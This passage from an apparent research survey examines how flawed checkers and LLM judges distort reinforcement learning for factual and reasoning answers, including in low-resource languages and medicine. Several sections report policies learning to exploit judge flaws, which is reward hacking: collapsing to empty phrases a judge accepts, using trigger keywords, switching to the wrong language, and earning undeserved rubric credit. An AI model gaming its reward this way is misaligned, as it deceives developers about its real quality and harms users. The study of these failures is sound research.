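The judge accepts all three correct answers and three of the five wrong ones, so J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is 0.40. If its errors were random, the policy would learn more slowly. But the errors favor one style of answer, so training makes that style more common and the policy gets worse, because answers in that style are half as likely to be correct.

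Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this on sums with several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the exact answer, they could add one specific flaw at a time to a perfect checker. These are the shares of new problems that two models solved in a single attempt after 500 steps:

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
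| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Randomly rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with keyword A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with keyword B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker rejected a format, the models stopped using it and then learned normally, but when it accepted near misses, their performance plateaued. By about step 50, the false-positive rate was close to 1, so nearly every answer in a group earned the same reward and GRPO had little training signal.

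The two keywords had different effects because the models associated them with different methods. The models added keyword A to calculations that were mostly sound, but when they used keyword B, they also used a method that ended in arbitrary numbers. Training reinforced that method and so destroyed their ability to do the calculations.

To predict which triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as how much better or worse than average the answers containing it really are. For the style in the invented example, it is −0.125 before dividing by the standard deviation, since 25% of those answers are correct and the group average is 37.5%. They then trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word trigger. Common phrases associated with worse answers led to collapse. The model trained with one such phrase, which appeared in 12.8% of the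 initial answers, ended at 2% accuracy. Another phrase had a similar conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. It gradually disappeared, and that model reached 89%. Phrases associated with better answers tended to produce plateaus.

The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm training. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, yet it produced worse models. The same flaw can also ruin training for one policy without affecting another. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote keyword B, so it learned as if the checker were perfect. Some flaws are hard to exploit. When the checker accepted any answer whose length fell in a certain range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and learning was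 only delayed.

### When the oracle is an LLM judge

Researchers planted the flaws in those checkers, but LLM judges have similar flaws that policies find on their own during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same short phrase, which the judge accepted even though it contained no answer. In another study, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly to outputs with no content.

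A judge can be very accurate on ordinary answers and still have a flaw that training can exploit, because ordinary answers rarely trigger it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rule-based and language-model checkers for maths. The language-model checkers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but policies exploited them more easily during training.

A judge's accuracy still roughly indicates whether it is usable. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 2,000 answers to reasoning questions, half of them correct, and gave each judge the reference answer. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters was right 81.1% of the time, one with 4 billion parameters 92.0%, and the best judge 95.9%. Gupta and Joshi report that training against judges with accuracies of 81% or less made a policy worse, while training against judges at 92% or more improved it.

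On a set that is half correct, J is twice the accuracy minus 1. If those accuracies come from the balanced set, they correspond to J values of 0.62 and 0.84. Rad and colleagues' model improved even at a J of 0.3, so 0.62 should have been more than enough if the errors had been random. The weaker judges probably made errors that the policy could exploit.

These two accuracies aren't reliable cut-offs for other tasks. Gupta and Joshi also cite a checklist-based judge that trained better policies than more accurate reward models. The comparison is still a reason for caution in factuality training, because the best judges in Seo and colleagues' test of factual claims had a J of about 0.72, between the two values, even though each was given the right document.

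### Why error rates drift, and how it looks to a developer

An oracle's error rates can change during training even if the oracle doesn't. Its false-positive rate is an average over the false claims that the policy makes, and training first removes the ones that the oracle catches, so the rate can rise.

The invented oracle from the first section accepted 60 of 200 false claims. As in the previous section, suppose that 50 of the 200 are misconceptions it shares with the policy, and that it accepts 45 of those and 15 of the other 150. Training then removes 80% of the other 150, leaving 30, and none of the shared misconceptions. The policy improves, making only 80 false claims. But the oracle accepts 48 of them (45 shared misconceptions and 3 others), so its false-positive rate has doubled from 0.30 to 0.60. If b is still 0.10, J has fallen from 0.60 to 0.30.

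The policy can also get better at making mistakes that are hard to spot. Judges catch fewer of the errors made by stronger models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) attributes this to weak models often making surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, that a judge can easily reject. However, it compared different models, not one model at different stages of training. False negatives can increase as well. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as policies become stronger.

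Drift doesn't always happen. The false-positive share stayed flat in Zhang's work, and Gupta and Joshi say drift is still a hypothesis for judges that see a reference answer, though they cite a weak medical judge that wrongly gave credit more often as training went on. Majority voting is the extreme case because the labels come from the policy's own answers.

Developers can detect these problems by having qualified people label a fresh sample of the policy's answers at intervals and comparing the results with the training reward:

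| Oracle's errors | Training reward | Accuracy on gold labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, J above 0 | Rises slowly | Rises slowly |
| Out of reach, correct answers still accepted | Rises, but is too high throughout | Rises |
| Exploitable, trigger compatible with correct answers | Approaches its maximum | Stalls |
| Exploitable, trigger at odds with correct answers | Approaches its maximum | Falls |

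The warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while gold-labelled accuracy doesn't. A reward higher than the true accuracy isn't alarming by itself, since Zhang's weak tests inflated the reward without measurable harm.

Plesner and colleagues replaced their Python tests with a judge that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score ended at 0.869, close to the 0.884 reached with real tests. They did only one training run with each judge, and didn't establish whether the policy had found a particular flaw in the smaller one.

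Gold labels for individual claims would not have revealed the Leon Wildes problem, because the claims about immigration law were correct. Annotators also need to rate whether each long answer addresses the question.

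## Reliability in low-resource languages

Nearly all the error rates in the earlier sections come from tests in English. In a language with little available text, an automatic fact-checker can go wrong at more points, and the losses in accuracy multiply. Researchers have measured only some of these losses, because most studies of LLM judges in such languages evaluate ratings of fluency or overall quality rather than verdicts on facts.

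### One claim through both oracles

Suppose a model writes a short biography in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and neighbouring countries. The subject is an invented local politician called Adeola Ojo. One claim is that she was born in Ibadan, which is true. An oracle that checks claims against evidence could still reject it at any of these steps:

| Step | What could go wrong |
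| --- | --- |
| Extract the claim | The Yoruba pronoun *ó* can mean "he", "she" or "it", so the splitting model attaches the birthplace to someone else |
| Find evidence | Yoruba Wikipedia has two sentences about her, and English Wikipedia has no article |
| Translate | "She" becomes "he", and the claim now seems to be about a male namesake |
| Judge | The judge misreads the Yoruba and sees a contradiction where there is none |

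In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) built an early multilingual version of FActScore. They avoided commercial translation systems because these didn't keep a person's gender consistent through a text.

Each step that gives true and false claims the same verdict lowers Youden's J. Suppose the judge has a J of 0.50 in Yoruba, with a and b both at 25%. Suppose also that translation garbles 10% of claims so badly that the judge rejects them, and that the search finds nothing for 60%. J is then 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.40, or 0.18, compared with 0.58 in the earlier example of an English judge that lacked evidence for 20% of claims. All these numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on what the developer does with claims that have no evidence:

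| Claims without evidence | False claims accepted (a) | True claims rejected (b) | Confidence taught for a 50% claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected | 9% | 73% | 18% |
| Accepted | 69% | 13% | 78% |

If the oracle rejects claims for which it finds no evidence, the model loses reward for nearly three quarters of its true claims. If the oracle accepts them, the model can write almost anything about Adeola Ojo without losing reward. Evidence is missing mostly for local subjects, so training with an oracle that rejects these claims would teach the model to avoid those subjects.

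A self-consistency check requires no Yoruba documents, but it does require a test of whether two answers mean the same thing. Suppose all ten samples correctly name Ibadan, four with tone marks (*Ìbàdàn*), three without them and three in English sentences. If the equivalence test puts these three forms in separate clusters, the entropy is 1.09 nats instead of 0. A cut-off of 0.5 then rejects a correct answer that the model gave every time. The check would also accept an error repeated in every sample, for example if a model trained on little text about the person in question always names Lagos, Nigeria's largest city.

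Samples in the wrong language are common in some settings. In *Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024), six open-weight models wrote biographies in 19 languages. They rarely wrote in Javanese or Malay when prompted to, and the Llama models often wrote Japanese in Latin letters.

### When the encyclopedia is short

Shafayat and colleagues tested how much the reference text matters. For 157 people whose biographies already had human verdicts, they replaced the English Wikipedia articles used as evidence with articles from other language editions, translated into English. The estimated share of true claims was almost exactly right with the English articles, somewhat off with the French, Spanish and German ones, and further off with the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones.

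Chinese isn't a low-resource language by any usual definition, so the amount of data in a language can't fully explain the checker's error. Article length predicted the error better, with the error falling roughly linearly as articles got longer. This is probably because short articles leave out many true facts, which the checker then rejects.

Combining Wikipedia articles in Asian languages reduced the error to about 0.2, on a scale where 1 would mean being wrong about every claim. Combining those in European languages, or in all languages except English, brought it close to zero. This is an easy improvement for people with articles in several languages but, as Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't help when a person's only article is a few lines long.

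English evidence can also be incomplete. Chataigner and colleagues translated Wikipedia pages from other languages and scored them against the English pages on the same people. They scored much lower than the English pages did when checked against themselves. Some of the gap may come from real contradictions or bad translation, but some must come from true statements that the English pages omit. A hallucination penalty based on English Wikipedia would punish a model for repeating those statements. The penalty would fall hardest on knowledge recorded in the original language but not in English.

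Even the English pages scored only 90% to 100% when the checker, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, had the same page as evidence. It therefore rejected up to a tenth of a page's claims in the easiest possible case, though current judges should do better.

Both studies probably understate the problem for local subjects. Chataigner and colleagues chose 485 people who had Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages, and Americans were heavily overrepresented. These people are much better documented than a local figure such as a council chair in Ibadan.

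### Whether to translate

A developer has three main options:

| Option | In its favour | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge the original claim against local evidence | No translation errors | Short articles, and a judge that reads the language poorly |
| Translate the claim and use English evidence | The most text and the strongest judges | Rejects true local facts that English sources omit |
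| Translate both the claim and the local evidence | Strong judges can use local facts | Short articles, and two chances for translation errors |

Evidence from 2024 favoured translating text into English for fact-checking. Shafayat and colleagues took English biographies with human verdicts, had GPT-4 translate them into eight languages, and ran their checker, which used GPT-3.5 to translate them back. The checker's scores correlated with human scores at 0.84 for the original English and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the translated versions, including Swahili and Bengali. On average, its estimate of the share of true claims was off by at most 4 percentage points.

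That test was too easy in one respect, because the texts were originally in English and every name and idea had an English equivalent that the second translation could recover. A biography written in Swahili might lose more in translation. The errors were also larger for individual biographies, with a standard deviation of 13 or 14 points in every language, including English. Translation added little to this noise, but the noise would still affect a reward.

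More recent evidence comes from Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*. Their judges read source text and a sentence and rule on whether the text supports the sentence, which makes this one of the few multilingual studies of factual verdicts with human labels. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported sentences. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives Youden's J:

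| Judge | English | French | German | Spanish | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Same, after training as a judge | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The untrained small judge was nearly useless in Hindi, but it was almost as bad in German. The questions seem to differ between languages, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, and a low score may partly reflect harder questions.

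Translating everything into English before judging raised balanced accuracy in Hindi for all four models tested, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. It mostly lowered accuracy in German, Spanish and French, by as much as 5.4 points. Alfano and colleagues suggest that translation helps when a judge performs poorly in the language. That seems right as long as the translator handles the language better than the judge does, which isn't guaranteed for Yoruba.

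Training the judge helped far more than translation did. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, translation added 2.6 points in Hindi and training added 23.8. The training data was all synthetic and in English. The model summarized documents faithfully, then wrote altered versions and summarized those too, which produced sentences that the original documents didn't support. It judged both kinds of sentence and learned from the judgments that matched the expected label. Adding other languages to the training data helped only where the starting model was proficient, and did harm where it was weak.

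So a developer with no labelled data in the target language could first train the judge in English and then test whether translation helps. But Hindi is the hardest language in that comparison, and models are trained on far more Hindi than Yoruba. Training in English may not work for Yoruba if the judge can't understand the sentences it has to check.

### Deciding whether two answers agree

The entailment test that groups samples in a self-consistency check can also compare an answer with a reference. On English questions, a small entailment model was right more than 92% of the time.

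Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, applied such a test to Armenian. Three models answered 50 questions about short paragraphs. A multilingual entailment model labelled each answer as following from the correct one, contradicting it, or neither (neutral), and people then judged the same answers. These are the disagreements and unclear cases for Llama 3.1 70B:

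| Entailment label | Human verdict | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Correct | 21 |
| Contradiction | Correct | 9 |
| Neutral | Wrong | 5 |
| Entailed | Wrong | 4 |

The test failed to recognize 30 correct answers. Another five answers received the verdict "does not know", so the test recognized at most six correct answers. A self-consistency check built on this test would split most correct answers into separate clusters and reject them.

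Some of this may have nothing to do with Armenian, because a full sentence usually contains more than a short reference answer and so doesn't strictly follow from it in any language. The study had no English comparison to separate the two causes. The counts are also rough. For Gemini 2.5, the paper lists 17 correct answers labelled as contradictions, but its reported hallucination rate of 30% implies only 15 contradictions in total. The study is good evidence that a developer should check the entailment model before using it, but it gives only a weak indication of how bad such models are in general.

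The same study's Burmese results show how an oracle of this kind would reward vague answers. The models answered 99 questions about mpox. The hallucination rate was the share of answers that contradicted the reference, with neutral answers counted in the total. SeaLLM, a regional model with 1.5 billion parameters, had a rate of 5.1% without worked examples in the prompt, compared with 8.1% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 11.4% for Gemini 2.5. But between 40% and 50% of SeaLLM's answers were very generic, which, as Trivedi and colleagues point out, lowered its hallucination rate.

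### Ratings of quality are a different measurement

Much of the evidence that judges are unreliable in low-resource languages concerns scores for overall quality. In the best-known study, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five judges score parallel texts in 25 languages. They report an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower in low-resource languages, and neither multilingual training nor a larger model improved it.

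Kappa measures consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. It can also understate agreement. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) used the same design, scoring reference texts written by people. Most of those texts deserved high scores, and kappa fell toward zero even though the raw scores agreed substantially, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly every score is a 5. Fu and Liu's kappa of 0.3 may be too low for the same reason.

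Mehrabi and colleagues released 1.07 million scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, from four open-weight judges in 27 languages, 18 of which they class as low-resource. When the researchers translated the judges' instructions into the language of the text, the Aya judge's average score for the same Yoruba texts fell by 2.16 points, while the Gemma judge's rose by 0.76. Mistranslated instructions could account for some of the shift, since native speakers checked the translations in only some of the languages.

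They also ranked the prompting methods by the average score each produced. On translation tasks, the rankings from different judges had an average correlation of 0.46 in high-resource languages and only 0.04 in low-resource ones. On question answering, however, the correlation was close to zero in all languages, including English and French, so the drop in translation can't be read as a general measure of how judges deteriorate.

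One of their prompting methods had the judge translate the text into English before scoring it. On average, this method had the lowest correlation with human ratings, 0.32, compared with 0.48 for the best method. This seems to contradict the Hindi result, but the task was different. The only human ratings outside English were for machine translations, and translating a clumsy translation back into English can hide the errors the judge should find. A factual error, such as a false birthplace, would remain after translation.

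Published studies often don't check LLM judges against human or gold labels. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or gold labels in at least one language, two tested only its consistency, and eight did neither. Three of those eight judged output in low-resource languages. One scored Nepali text, one covered 18 languages including Swahili and Telugu, and one scored answers to questions in Yoruba.

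The count of 23 validated papers is generous, since it includes one that built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Where researchers tested judges directly, the survey reports lower agreement with human raters for Bengali and Odia. It also cites a study of nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human opinions differed, most strongly in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. If factual judges are lenient in the same way, their false-positive rates will be highest in those languages.

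### Hallucination rates from an imperfect detector

A detector that makes mistakes can still give a useful estimate of how often models hallucinate if someone has measured those mistakes. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tried this for 30 languages. They machine-translated about 30,000 English training examples and trained one detector on all the languages together. The detector reads a Wikipedia article and an answer, and marks the hallucinated words. They then adjusted its counts for its precision and recall in each language. A later section explains this correction.

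Precision and recall have to come from labelled answers. For all 30 languages, GPT-4 wrote answers and planted errors in them, so the positions of the errors were known. For five languages, human annotators also marked the errors they found. These are the detector's F1 scores against each set of labels:

| Language | GPT-4's labels | Human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 89.5 | 65.0 |
| Russian | 89.1 | 65.5 |
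| Turkish | 86.4 | 72.5 |
| Arabic | 82.5 | 61.6 |
| Chinese | 69.7 | 58.7 |

The detector scores much higher on GPT-4's labels, partly because GPT-4 also created the errors in the detector's training data. This matters less for estimating rates, since the correction can work with a mediocre detector if its precision and recall are known. In most of the 15 combinations of language and model, the two sets of labels led to estimates within 2 percentage points of each other. Most estimates were between 4% and 14% of the text.

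ul Islam and colleagues take this as support for using GPT-4's labels alone in the other 25 languages. But all five test languages have plenty of text, and GPT-4 writes them well. In a language that it writes badly, its planted errors may look quite different from a model's natural ones. The human labels weren't fully independent either. Where five annotators had marked the same answers, the researchers kept the labels of whoever agreed most with GPT-4.

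Their main finding was that hallucination rates, after adjusting for answer length, didn't appear to depend on how much text a language has online. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, reached the opposite conclusion with detectors for 30 European languages. Icelandic had the highest rates of the four languages they report on, with at least one hallucination in up to 60% of the answers from a very small Qwen model.

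The two studies measure different things. Thoresen and Smart count answers that depart from a supplied text or contradict themselves, so a model that reads Icelandic poorly will do badly even on well-documented subjects. Ul Islam and colleagues asked open questions based on Wikipedia articles, which leaves out subjects without an article. Both relied on detectors trained on synthetic errors, and a detector that marks too many correct words as errors in Icelandic would also raise the measured hallucination rate there. The smaller languages still have too few human labels to show how much of any gap between languages comes from the models and how much from the detectors.

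### Training against a weak judge

None of the studies above trained a model with a factuality penalty in a low-resource language. The closest analogues are two experiments with other rewards, and their results support different conclusions.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained models to translate between 101 languages without human translations. The reward came from a quality estimator, a model that scores a translation by comparing it with the source sentence. Even the best available estimator could give high scores to text in the wrong language. For one English sentence meant to be translated into Chinese, it gave a Korean translation −2.4 and an English paraphrase −3.1, on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect.

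Training with GRPO amplified these blind spots. The table shows BLEU and xCOMET scores for LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual Llama model, averaged over translation from a set of representative languages. BLEU measures word overlap with a human translation. xCOMET is a learned quality score, which the researchers set to its minimum for output in the wrong language.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (human: 62 tokens) | BLEU | xCOMET |
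| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| Estimator only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Estimator and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| Estimator, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

When the estimator was the only reward, the model almost stopped writing in the requested language. Adding a language identification program fixed this by giving any output in the wrong language −25. But the model still added material that wasn't in the source. Its xCOMET score rose while its BLEU score fell below that of the untrained model, so a developer who watched only xCOMET would have seen an improvement. The final reward also compares the words of the source and the translation, which penalizes both additions and omissions.

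Human raters confirmed that the repaired reward worked. For translations from English into Kannada, they preferred the trained model's version 51% of the time and rated the two versions equal 39% of the time. For Azerbaijani into Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 34%.

A factuality oracle could also fail to penalize answers in the wrong language. If English answers are easier to support with evidence, a policy can raise its reward by answering Yoruba questions in English. The language check would work here without changes, since the main identification program that Liu and colleagues used covers more than 1,600 languages. But a biography has no source sentence for the word comparison to use, so a developer would need another way to detect omissions and padding, such as the relevance terms described earlier.

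The Norwegian experiment is more encouraging. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained a Norwegian model on its own answers, with rewards from a judge that wrote poor Norwegian. Five native speakers preferred the trained model's writing to the judge's in 92% of comparisons, and to that of a model trained on machine-translated answers in 67.5%.

The researchers then repeated the training with eight different judges. On an automatic scale from 0 to 100, the judges' own fluency ranged from 39 to 84, but every trained model scored between 92 and 94. The models kept their fluency because they learned only from text they had generated. Training on even a small amount of machine-translated text beforehand lowered the score from 94.2 to 91.0. For factuality training, this suggests translating claims inside the oracle, where the policy is never exposed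 to the result, and keeping translated answers out of the training data.

The experiment doesn't show that a weak judge can teach facts. Samuel and colleagues measured fluency, which the reward didn't target, and didn't test whether the weaker judges produced less accurate models. Sainz and colleagues (2025), whose work on Basque they cite, also had native speakers rate fluency. In the main Norwegian experiment, the judge had a correct English answer to each question, so it didn't need to know the facts or find evidence. All eight judges also understood Norwegian well, answering 86% to 92% of reading-comprehension questions correctly. A judge ruling on Adeola Ojo's birthplace would have no stored answer to consult and might not understand the sentence.

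## Reliability in specialist fields and on obscure facts

Evidence can also be scarce in English. Sometimes no document states the fact, or the relevant documents are behind a paywall or contradict each other. In other cases the evidence is freely available and clear, but only a specialist can tell whether it supports the claim.

### Three claims that are hard to check

Take three invented claims:

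- "Edith Marlow, a botanist, taught at a school in Ludlow." This is true, but only the school's paper records mention it.
- "You can take 20 mg a day", in reply to a patient with kidney disease. That is the standard adult dose of the drug, but this patient should take no more than 10 mg.
- "In *Harker v. Lowe* (1987), the court ordered the landlord to pay." There is no such case, and the search can't read the subscription database that lists the real ones.

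Each oracle would probably respond as follows:

| Oracle | Botanist (true) | Dose (false) | Court case (false) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among samples | Rejects, because the model guesses a different town each time | Accepts, because every sample gives the standard dose | Rejects, unless the model keeps inventing the same case |
| Claim-by-claim check | Rejects, because it finds nothing | Accepts, because a guideline gives 20 mg | Rejects, because it finds nothing |
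| Contradiction check | Accepts, because nothing contradicts it | Accepts, unless the search returns a page on kidney disease | Accepts, because nothing contradicts it |
| Judge without evidence | Could go either way | Accepts, because the dose is familiar | Accepts if the name sounds real |

The claim-by-claim check gets the court case right only by luck, because it would also reject a genuine case from the same database. Its J for such cases is therefore 0.

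In the dose example, the error can arise before anyone looks for evidence. If the splitting step turns the answer into "adults can take 20 mg a day", the claim no longer mentions the patient and becomes true. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,524 passages from medical answers twice, once as general statements and once for the patient in question. The two labels differed for 124 passages, or 4.9%. The paper's totals imply that only about 20 of these were like the dose, correct in general but wrong for the patient. The other 100 or so were wrong in general but correct for the patient, so a judge that ignores the patient would more often reject a good answer than accept a bad one.

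### How missing evidence becomes a label

In an earlier example, the search found nothing for 20% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Suppose instead that it finds nothing for a share m₁ of true claims and a share m₀ of false ones. If the developer switches from accepting these claims to rejecting them, a falls by m₀ and b rises by m₁, so J changes by m₀ − m₁.

The table uses invented values of m₁ and m₀ and a judge that errs on 14% of claims of either kind when it has evidence:

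| Subject | True claims without evidence | False claims without evidence | Rule | a | b | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous person | 5% | 60% | Reject | 6% | 18% | 0.76 |
| Famous person | 5% | 60% | Accept | 66% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Obscure person | 70% | 80% | Reject | 3% | 74% | 0.23 |
| Obscure person | 70% | 80% | Accept | 83% | 4% | 0.13 |

For a famous person, rejecting claims after an empty search raises J above the judge's own 0.72. For an obscure person like Edith Marlow, neither rule leaves much signal, because rejecting claims after an empty search penalizes 74% of true claims, and accepting them lets through 83% of false ones.

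### Why accepted claims about obscure people are less reliable

A claim that an oracle accepts is less likely to be true when the subject is obscure, even if the oracle's error rates a and b stay the same, because the policy makes more false claims about obscure subjects. Min and colleagues found support for 80% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies of the best-known people, but only 16% in those of the most obscure. If an oracle accepted 30% of false claims (a = 0.30) and rejected 10% of true ones (b = 0.10), 92% of the claims it accepted would be true in the first group and 36% in the second.

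The 16% may be too low, because short Wikipedia articles leave out true facts. Gold labels based on the same source as the oracle have the same gaps, so they would count its wrongful rejections as correct. To measure an oracle's accuracy on obscure people, annotators need sources that the oracle doesn't search, such as local archives.

### What evidence filters leave out

Some developers avoid the problem by training only on prompts they can find evidence for. For Binary RAR, the all-or-nothing reward that penalizes contradictions, Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded every prompt for which they retrieved fewer than three documents, so the penalty never applied to the questions with the least evidence.

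Keeping those prompts wouldn't have helped much. If there are no documents, nothing can contradict an answer, so all eight answers to a prompt earn a reward of 1 and GRPO has no differences to learn from. With one or two documents, the reward would penalize only the errors those documents covered.

Despite the filter, the trained model abstained on more than half of the PopQA questions, so its caution carried over to questions outside the training set. The filter therefore doesn't mean that the model guesses freely about obscure subjects. But every PopQA question has a recorded answer, so the result doesn't show what the model does when nobody has recorded the fact. The overall abstention rate also doesn't show whether it abstained more often on less-known subjects.

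The filter also counts documents per prompt rather than per claim. A question about a well-known town would pass, but the answer could still name an invented mayor whom none of the saved pages mention, and the reward would accept that claim. A model could therefore learn to be careful only about well-documented facts.

Evaluations use similar filters. Iqbal and colleagues scored judges on only 327 of the 750 consumer health claims in HealthFC, because experts had labelled the evidence for the other 423 as insufficient. An oracle used in training would be given both kinds of claim, but these scores apply to fewer than half of the claims in HealthFC.

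### How often medical experts agree

The physicians who provide gold labels also disagree with each other. Four studies measured their agreement on quite different tasks:

- Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark short answers from five models to 200 questions. The physicians could see a reference answer.
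- *MedPRMBench* (2026) had pairs of practising physicians in China look for errors in 5,763 steps of medical reasoning.
- *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* had two experts check 129 generated claims against systematic reviews.
- Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, had five clinical experts check health claims from Reddit against ten abstracts of clinical trials per claim.

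| Study | Agreement between experts | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *MedPRMBench* | 85% | 0.69 |
| Philipp and colleagues | 84% | 0.61 |
| *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* | 69% | 0.52 |
| Joseph and colleagues, final round | Not reported | 0.12 |

The highest figure may be somewhat inflated. The physicians in that study started from an automatic annotation of the errors and corrected it where they disagreed with it, which could have made their answers more similar.

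The lowest figure, a kappa of 0.12, comes from only five claims. The experts chose "No Relevant Abstracts" in 20 of the 25 judgments and were unanimous on three of the claims. Kappa tends to be low when one label dominates, so this figure makes the experts look more divided than they were. More importantly, they could rarely check the claims, even though the researchers had filtered out those that trials couldn't verify.

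One post asked whether grapefruit changes how two epilepsy drugs work. No trial has tested this, and one may not be feasible. Joseph and colleagues found that other claims involved no treatment to test, or could be tested only in a trial that would be unethical or of little use to medicine. Some claims were vague. For example, the experts couldn't tell whether a person who called pineapple juice "good for sinus issues" meant immediate relief or gradual improvement.

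### How judges compare with physicians

When given a reference answer, the best language-model judges agree with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with each other. Philipp and colleagues compared nine models with the physicians' majority verdict. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.71 for the average physician measured against the other nine. The weakest judge, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, had a kappa of 0.33. The questions came from flashcards for German medical students and had short answers, so the judges mostly had to decide whether two phrases meant the same thing.

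The models abstained from judging answers much less often than physicians did. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained, although their instructions allowed it.

Four of the five models that judged their own answers also accepted them 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. Some of these extra acceptances could be correct, because the comparison was with other models, not physicians. The gap is still a reason to avoid training a policy against a judge from its own family.

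Without a reference answer or a search, judges do far worse. Iqbal and colleagues tested six models on physician-labelled claims from 276 answers to medical questions. The judges' F1 scores for finding false claims ranged from 0.24 to 0.34. When annotators grouped related claims into passages, the scores rose to between 0.28 and 0.43. Grouping helps because splitting "A because B" into two claims can hide a false link between two true statements.

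Only 13.6% of the passages were false as general statements, which makes a high F1 hard to reach. Marking every passage as false would give an F1 of 0.24. A judge that caught half of the false passages and wrongly rejected 13% of the true ones would have a J of about 0.37 and an F1 of 0.43, the same F1 as the best judge, GPT-5.4. Newer models will know more medicine, but that won't help them check facts that nobody has recorded.

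### Training against a medical judge

The weak medical judge that Gupta and Joshi mention comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts. Each prompt had a rubric, a list of criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". A judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

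They trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models checked the verdicts:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| False positives, as a share of all verdicts | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| False negatives, as a share of all verdicts | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Newly credited criteria that were wrong, during training | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |

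The false-positive and false-negative figures are shares of all verdicts, so they are smaller than a and b would be. For the last row, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, every 25 steps, and counted those that all three panel models rejected. By the end, about two-thirds of the policy's gains from the weak judge were undeserved. Two larger Qwen policies showed a similar rise.

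Training with the weak judge still raised the model's score on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200. The score then slipped to 0.28, even though the weak judge's reward kept rising throughout training. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.32 and stayed there.

No physician checked the verdicts in the training runs, and each setting had only one medical run. But the researchers compared all the judges with medical experts on about 3,200 other verdicts. The strong judge had a macro F1 of 80.2, about the same as the panel members, and the weak judge had 76.3. Judges only 4 points apart on a fixed test can therefore behave very differently in training.

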